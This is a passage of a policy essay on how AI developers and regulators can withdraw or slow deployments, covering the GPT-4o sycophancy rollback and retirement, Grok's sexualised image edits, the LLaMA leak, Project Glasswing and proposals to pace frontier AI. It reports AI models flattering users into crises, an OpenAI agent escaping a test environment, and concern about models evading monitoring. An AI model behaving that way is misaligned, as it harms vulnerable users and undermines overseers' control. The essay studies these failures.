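The objections came from staff who tried the model themselves. OpenAI says some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off" but did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a warning about the harm that then occurred, and better tests might have made less difference than OpenAI implies. In both accounts, managers trusted the favourable numbers over the testers.

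A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. The training had the same flaw, since OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI could not take back the advice the model had given during those four days. The version it restored, from late March, was also too flattering. After users complained about the April update, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model remained sycophantic until GPT-5 replaced it in August, more than four months after the March update.

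OpenAI had early signs of that problem. In March, Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the staff who investigated misuse were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. The reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was responsible, but they are serious enough that a company would want to find them before reporters did.

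After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback. The trial might catch flattery if the company asks users what is wrong with the model as well as whether they like it.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that consumers got no transition period, while businesses could still use the old models through the API. OpenAI made the change partly to spare people a confusing menu of models. It would also have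 moved them to a safer model, since GPT-5 was less likely to validate delusions, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford later found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems.

The protest started within hours. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called it "a mistake" to suddenly remove the models that people depended on in their work.

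Work was only one reason for the protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the removal. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business, and others mourned it as a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same way.

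Arthur's model of lock-in does not explain this attachment. GPT-4o did not become more useful to one person because others had adopted it, and a subscriber could start using GPT-5 without buying anything. People stood to lose the prompts they had refined, the habits they had formed and, for some, a relationship, all developed through their own long use of the model. The new model could be better on every test and still be a poor replacement for them. Such dependence can build up quickly, and it is hard for a developer to see because usage figures do not distinguish people who are attached to a model from those who have never bothered to change the default setting.

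OpenAI next tried to limit the restored model's harms without withdrawing it. In September 2025, Wu writes, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Some users objected that OpenAI was passing off a different model as the one they had chosen. In October Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it harmed others, and he promised to keep it for paying adults.

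The company nevertheless retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first attempt. It had given 15 days' notice, explaining that newer models offered adjustable warmth and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). The Wall Street Journal also attributed the retirement to the model's potential for harm, which officials had said in internal meetings they found difficult to contain (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*). Shortly before the retirement, a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users.

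The figure of 0.1 per cent understates how many people wanted the model. Campaigners pointed out that free users could not select it and that paying users had to switch back from GPT-5 by hand. With a user base of ChatGPT's size, 0.1 per cent could still be hundreds of thousands of people. But the second removal came after people had had six months to try the alternatives, and this time OpenAI did not give way. It's hard to tell how much the smaller number of users, the better substitutes and the lawsuits each contributed to that.

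Withdrawing GPT-4o could not undo the harm it had done and may have caused more. One man told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. A former family therapist feared that losing it might drive some users to suicide. Suddenly removing a model that encourages dependence is most dangerous for the people most exposed to it, so a developer that waits for clear evidence of harm faces a more painful withdrawal. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own imitations.

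Businesses have had much longer to prepare. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove the remaining standard versions of GPT-4o from its programming interface on 14 January 2027, although on the same page it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continues, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By 11 October, a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of a March 2025 version, arguing that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. None of those categories covers the harms that appeared, which were emotional dependence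 and the encouragement of delusions. The March version also seems to be the sycophantic one that OpenAI restored after the April rollback, and OpenAI could no longer correct it once the weights were published.

The coalition also made a smaller request, that OpenAI promise not to delete the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that it would keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights costs little and makes a withdrawal reversible. A developer can bring a model back if retiring it turns out to be a mistake, or if researchers later need it to study a harm, without having given anyone else a copy.

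### Grok's image editing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that people can use inside X, his social network. On 29 December 2025 it launched a feature that let users ask Grok to alter pictures. Two days later Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and users began asking the chatbot to undress or sexualise photographs of real women and children.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the images Grok posted over the following days were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised pictures of men, women and children. It also estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The two totals are compatible because the group counted more kinds of picture and relied on a statistical model.

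Outsiders found the problem almost at once because Grok posted many of its answers publicly. On 5 January the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images. Just over half contained people in minimal clothing, and most of those people were women. Outside researchers had not had a comparable chance to notice a harm from ChatGPT within days, because its conversations were private.

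By The Decoder's chronology, X first restricted the feature on 8 January, eight days after the flood of images began. The newspaper's lower estimate works out to an average of about 200,000 images a day. Nolan (2026) reported Grok's 9 January announcement that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. But the limit applied only to requests made in public replies. TechSpot (2026) found that free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, by pressing on an image in X's app, or in Grok's separate app.

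On 14 January, after government investigations and national bans, X announced a second set of restrictions. According to DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. X also blocked Grok on its site from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. It evidently could have blocked them elsewhere too.

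The second set of restrictions also had gaps. A think tank's mid-January analysis found that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). After X announced the new limits, nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, and to 29 of 43 five days later, even though reporters had said that the people shown did not consent. With so few requests, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could well be due to chance.

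Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. This is the best evidence that xAI could have done more, because it shows that other companies knew how to build such a safeguard. It doesn't show how quickly xAI could have added one to a product already in use.

X could delete pictures from its own site, but not the copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere. It was slow to delete even the pictures on its own site. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January. The sample had only about 100 such images, so the percentage is rough, but researchers had already found these pictures.

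### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA without deciding to release it to the public. In February 2023 it offered the model's weights, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied individually and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta meant to choose who could study the model, but each approved researcher received a complete copy.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan, and people began sharing them over a network with no central computer to switch off. The leak was detected almost immediately because the link was public. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them, but this didn't remove the copies people already had. It continued to supply the weights to approved researchers. Within about two weeks of Meta's announcement, a programmer had published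 software that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop.

Vetting the recipients could not have made this arrangement safe for long. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the file, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is then 39 per cent with 100 recipients and over 99 per cent with 1,000. Letting more researchers examine a model therefore makes a leak more likely, unless the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

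The same month, researchers at Stanford University trained a version of LLaMA to follow instructions, called it Alpaca and let the public try it on a website. Because they hosted the website, they could take it down, and they did so within about a week, citing its cost and the weakness of their content filters. Their training data and code stayed online, so other people with LLaMA's weights could still make something very similar.

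No one knows how much harm the leak did, because people ran their copies privately and Meta had no record of what they asked the model to do. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of a leak. The following month Meta, which had tried to limit who held LLaMA, released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses.

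### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, an American company that helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, published the weights of version 1.5 in October 2022. Anyone could download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The model became a common basis for other image generators, and people used some of these to make sexual images of children.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge index of online pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. The observatory recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. By then version 1.5 had been public for 14 months.

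Runway deleted its page in late August 2024, eight months after the recommendation. It described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Runway did not say it was responding to a known harm, so the case is weak evidence about how a company responds to one, but it is better evidence about what such a late removal can achieve.

Programs that automatically fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone updated the address. Other accounts soon offered the same weights, including on Hugging Face itself, and anyone who had already downloaded the file could go on using it, including to make illegal images.

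### Hosting, dependence and willingness

| Case | Where the model ran | Time before the problem was public | What the developer did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's computers | Almost none | Restored the previous version about four days after full release | Advice already given, and a milder form of the same fault |
| GPT-4o retirement | OpenAI's computers | About a year for the most serious harms | Removed it, restored it within days, and retired it 190 days after the first removal | Injuries to users, and distress at the loss |
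| Grok image editing | xAI's computers | A few days | Restricted it after 8 days and again after 14 | Saved and reposted images, and gaps in the restrictions |
| LLaMA | Recipients' computers | Almost none after the leak | Sent takedown notices | Every copy |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Users' computers | 14 months to the Stanford report | Deleted the official page eight months later | Every copy |

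Whether the developer hosted the model itself made the clearest difference. OpenAI and xAI could change their services for all users, while Meta and Runway could affect only the supply of new copies. Meta learned of the leak almost immediately but still could not reverse it.

The two GPT-4o cases offer the best comparison for judging the effect of dependence, because the company, the product and the technical means of replacement were the same. In April OpenAI withdrew a version that people had used for days, and users welcomed the change. In August it withdrew a model that had been the default for well over a year, and had to restore it. The comparison is imperfect because many people disliked the April version, while some preferred GPT-4o to its successor. Still, it suggests that withdrawal is easy only for a short period after each release, and that this period can end before anyone has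 found the harms that take longer to appear.

Grok shows most clearly why a developer's willingness to withdraw something has to be judged separately from its technical ability to do so. xAI hosted the model, the harm was visible within days, and few people can have depended on a feature that was two weeks old. Yet the company's first restriction left several routes to the feature open. OpenAI's willingness also varied. It acted within days when the flattery embarrassed it in public, but kept the milder version for months because that version was better at mathematics and coding. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

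Five public cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often attempts at correction succeed. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and cancelled the April update, few people outside the company would have heard of it. Harms that nobody noticed are also missing. Reporters and researchers find it much easier to document a ridiculous answer or an indecent picture than a slow loss of skill, so the record probably overrepresents harms that were discovered within days.

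## How much time does a staged release buy when rivals are close behind?

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it but can't stop other companies from building a similar one. For example, several groups had reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 before its staged release ended. Restricting a model therefore gives its developer a limited window, from the first restricted release until comparable systems exist outside the developer's control.

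The time bought by a staged release can run out in two stages. Once a rival hosts a comparable model, the two companies can still filter or withdraw the ability, but both have to act. Nobody can withdraw the ability after a developer publishes open weights for a comparable model.

### How far behind are open-weights models?

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weights model lags behind closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) by counting back from its release to the date when a closed model first scored at least as well on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index that combines several difficult tests. In June 2026 the open-weights model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

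Other researchers used different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI later made its own cyber estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

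| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weights models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
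| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because a developer can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident. A developer worried about one dangerous skill should use the lag for that skill, since the average lag over many skills may be longer or shorter.

None of these figures directly measures how long a developer's newest model will stay ahead. A backward lag measures how long ago closed models first had the abilities that open models have now. In June 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the index where GLM-5.2 scored 51. Nobody could yet measure how long open models would take to make up those nine points. The backward lag predicts that time only if progress continues at its recent pace and the newest model is not an unusually large step.

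### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic thought it had taken such a step with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, and at writing exploits, the working code that uses them. Nolan (2026) reported that the company worried the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

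Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more. The policy group IAPS calls this approach "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The approach depends on defenders and attackers wanting the same ability, so that whoever gets it first has an advantage.

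On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had replaced a limit on who could use such a model with a limit on what they could use it for. Defenders' head start over attackers lasted only as long as those safeguards worked.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's testers at AISI, describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. The improvement was greater on simulated attacks that require many steps.

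Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, it concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

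When rivals caught up therefore depends on the ability being measured. On the benchmarks the sceptics cited, a rival had caught up by the time of Epoch AI's review, about nine weeks after the announcement. A seven-month lead over the trend in developing exploits meant that a typical leading model would reach the same level in early November.

By the time of the House committees' November report, Zhipu's newest open-weights model may also have matched that level. If so, the window closed for good after at most seven and a half months. The earlier estimates suggest 11 to 14 months, which is a seven-month lead plus the usual open-weights lag of four to seven months in cyber abilities. Either progress sped up after April or the report's comparison of the two models overrated Zhipu's.

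### Did defenders use the time?

A security flaw can harm users until someone has reported it, the software's maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it. Mythos Preview sped up the search for flaws, but the later steps still depend largely on people, some of them volunteers.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4 per cent had therefore been marked as fixed. If all 217 repairs came after the April announcement, maintainers were fixing about 30 flaws a month, and at that pace fixing the rest would take more than 13 years.

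In its account of Glasswing, Anthropic emphasises its aim of securing the world's most critical software. A raw count of flaws is a poor test of that aim because it gives a flaw in an obscure program the same weight as one in an operating system. It may also omit flaws that partners repaired in their own products. Since the launch, Anthropic has reorganised the programme into three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for, and has added newer models.

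These are fair reasons not to call Glasswing a failure, but the backlog remains. An attacker with a comparable model can look for the same flaws, and maintainers who have received a report but not acted on it are no safer than before. A longer window would probably have done little by itself, since at 30 repairs a month, two more months would have fixed about 60 more flaws. Paying maintainers, or using AI to write and test repairs as well as to find flaws, might have achieved more than a longer window.

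### Anthropic's slowdown

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced several further steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely, although he considers stopping infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

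Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, and a commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. An outsider can't easily rule this out. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the decision.

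Even a genuine six-week delay may barely postpone dangerous abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that such a delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods.

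The 14-day wait could matter more because it repeats with each new model. Its effect is still small, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures don't independently support Lifland's. The table includes the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

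| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | About 4 weeks (Lifland) | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) | 126 days for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |

All these figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland describes his as highly uncertain. They also assume that the wait stays in force while AI increasingly automates its own development. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is 5 to 10 per cent of that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon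 who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

A company's lead also limits what it can achieve by slowing down. Suppose its nearest rival is three months behind and keeps its own pace. If the leader delays a new model by six weeks, the world gets the model's abilities six weeks later, but defenders with early access have only six weeks before the rival catches up. If the leader delays by four months, the rival gets there first, and the abilities arrive only three months later than they would have. The leader has three months to divide between making the model safer and giving defenders a head start.

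This calculation underestimates the time gained if the rival depends on the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. The effect should be strongest for companies that copy the most and weakest for rivals such as OpenAI that do their own frontier research.

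### Proposals for acting together

Many people inside the companies say the companies cannot solve this problem alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. When Amodei called on the industry to pace itself in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

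Developers who agree to slow down must still decide what to limit. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested limiting perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and a lower value means better prediction. If the model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.) A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

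Developers would agree on a perplexity that none would go below until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

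OpenAI's proposal resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but without a regulator. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or a penalty for exceeding the limit. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after one of its agents escaped a test environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

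Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The first problem is that a limit on loss misses what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model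 first.

A developer could also cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making it less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model trained never to use the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

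His criticism is persuasive against using loss as the only limit. But Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not reflect advances outside pretraining and had proposed using it with other measurements, so they disagree less than their exchange suggests. Loss has one advantage over Kaplan's additions, which is that developers can measure it before they finish the model, when stopping is still fairly inexpensive. They can test a model's ability to evade monitoring only once they have a model that might do so.

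Larsen and his co-authors think a perplexity limit would be useful but weaker than a limit on the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then shift most of that power to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would buy a year. Companies could still earn money from their chips, which might make the cap easier to accept than a pause.

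### Is one company's restraint futile?

The case against acting alone is that if a rival will soon have the same ability, a cautious company gives up its influence and income for a short delay, and the rival may be less careful. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60 per cent chance in anyone else's.

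But every company can make the same calculation. If each trusts itself more than the others, none stops, even if all would prefer that everyone did. The calculation also relies on the company's opinion of itself, which is hardly impartial. So the argument is a better reason for a common rule than a justification for what any one company does without it.

Amodei answers that restraint spreads, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but it is his own account and he gives no figures. The recent publication of loss figures is better evidence. OpenAI published its figures even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its position, as Pachocki says in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares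 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic followed OpenAI's example within about two weeks, which suggests that the effect does not depend on one unusually responsible company. Still, delaying a model sets a company back much more than publishing a graph does, so companies may be slower to copy a delay.

The other argument for acting alone is that it gives defenders time, but how useful that time is depends on what they have to do. A company told about a serious flaw in its software can often repair it within a few months, so a window of nine weeks or seven months helps if the work starts at once. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI reliably safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and he concludes that it requires an international agreement. A short window also helps little against slow social harms, because rivals will have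 released many models that do the same damage before anyone notices it.

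## Who besides the developer can stop a deployment?

A company that hosts its model can switch it off, but it earns money by keeping the model running, and much of the harm may fall on people who never chose to take part. In Issues in Science and Technology, Taylor mentions experiments with biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and mobile-phone companies that let firms test new financial products on their African customers. A refugee who needs the payment can hardly leave the trial. Van de Poel therefore wanted a democratically legitimate body to approve an experiment, and wanted it to be clear who is responsible for stopping it.

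Public bodies can also fail to stop a deployment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about natural resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take without ruining the stock. Under political pressure, officials resolve this uncertainty in favour of a larger catch, so fleets overfish even where laws exist to prevent it. Because uncertainty favours whichever side doesn't have to prove its case, it matters who bears the burden of proof, how long the proof takes, and whether the technology stays in use in the meantime.

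### Staged release written into law

The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC requires genetically modified organisms to be released in stages. Under its "step by step" principle, a company may loosen containment and enlarge a release only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one will be safe enough for people and the environment. A crop is typically grown in a greenhouse, then in small field trials, before it goes on sale.

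Under the directive, the company has to assess the risks and get written consent from a national authority before each field trial. The authority has 90 days to reply, and silence does not count as consent. The directive also allows for later correction. Permission to sell the crop lasts at most ten years before renewal, the company has to monitor the crop's effects, and a member state that learns of a new danger can provisionally ban it.

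Approval can also be extremely slow. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 for permission to sell its insect-resistant maize 1507 to European farmers for planting. Twelve years later, the EU's General Court ruled that the European Commission had failed to act on the application. Because the company bore the burden of proof, the delay kept the maize out of farmers' fields, so it did neither good nor harm there. But under the directive, each step is meant to inform the next, which can't happen while officials leave a step undecided.

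Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition before seeing the full evidence, if an early result is likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth. In a trial of 463 women, 37 per cent of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those on a placebo. In a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, the drug made practically no difference. About 11 per cent of each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies of women who received the drug were no healthier than the others.

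The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. The failure to confirm a benefit was sufficient grounds for withdrawal, so the agency did not have to prove that Makena hurt anyone. The manufacturer therefore formally bore the burden of proof. But the drug stayed on sale throughout the dispute, so the manufacturer kept earning revenue from it and patients kept receiving injections that apparently did not help them.

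Approval had also made the drug harder to test. American doctors were already prescribing Makena, and few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, so about three-quarters of the women in the confirmatory trial came from other countries. The manufacturer then argued that the result might not apply to American women. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing such approval.

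A state regulator can stop a deployment quickly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, effective immediately.

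The department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. It could therefore send Cruise back to an earlier stage, letting it keep its permit to test with safety drivers. Cruise could appeal, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime.

Even a regulator that can act at once first has to find out what happened, and part of the 22-day delay came from the department's reliance on Cruise for that information. Officials said that Cruise at first showed them a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise denied this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

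### Testing AI on the public in the EU

The EU's AI Act exempts most research and testing that takes place before a system goes on the market. But, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) indicates, it treats testing in real-world conditions separately. Article 60 lets a company try out a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, on real people before selling it. The main conditions are:

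- A national authority approves the testing plan, although in most countries 30 days of silence counts as approval.
- The people involved give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses.
- They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of another six.
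- People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. An employer testing a recruitment system could meet the last condition by keeping every application and having a person reconsider the rejected ones before filling the job.

These conditions come close to what van de Poel and Bergen wanted, but Article 60 does not require trials, so a company can avoid the conditions by not running one. A seed company, by contrast, cannot sell a modified crop that it has never tried in a field. Article 60 also covers only high-risk systems, so the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can still release it to everyone at once. And a year is too short to reveal harms that build up over several years.

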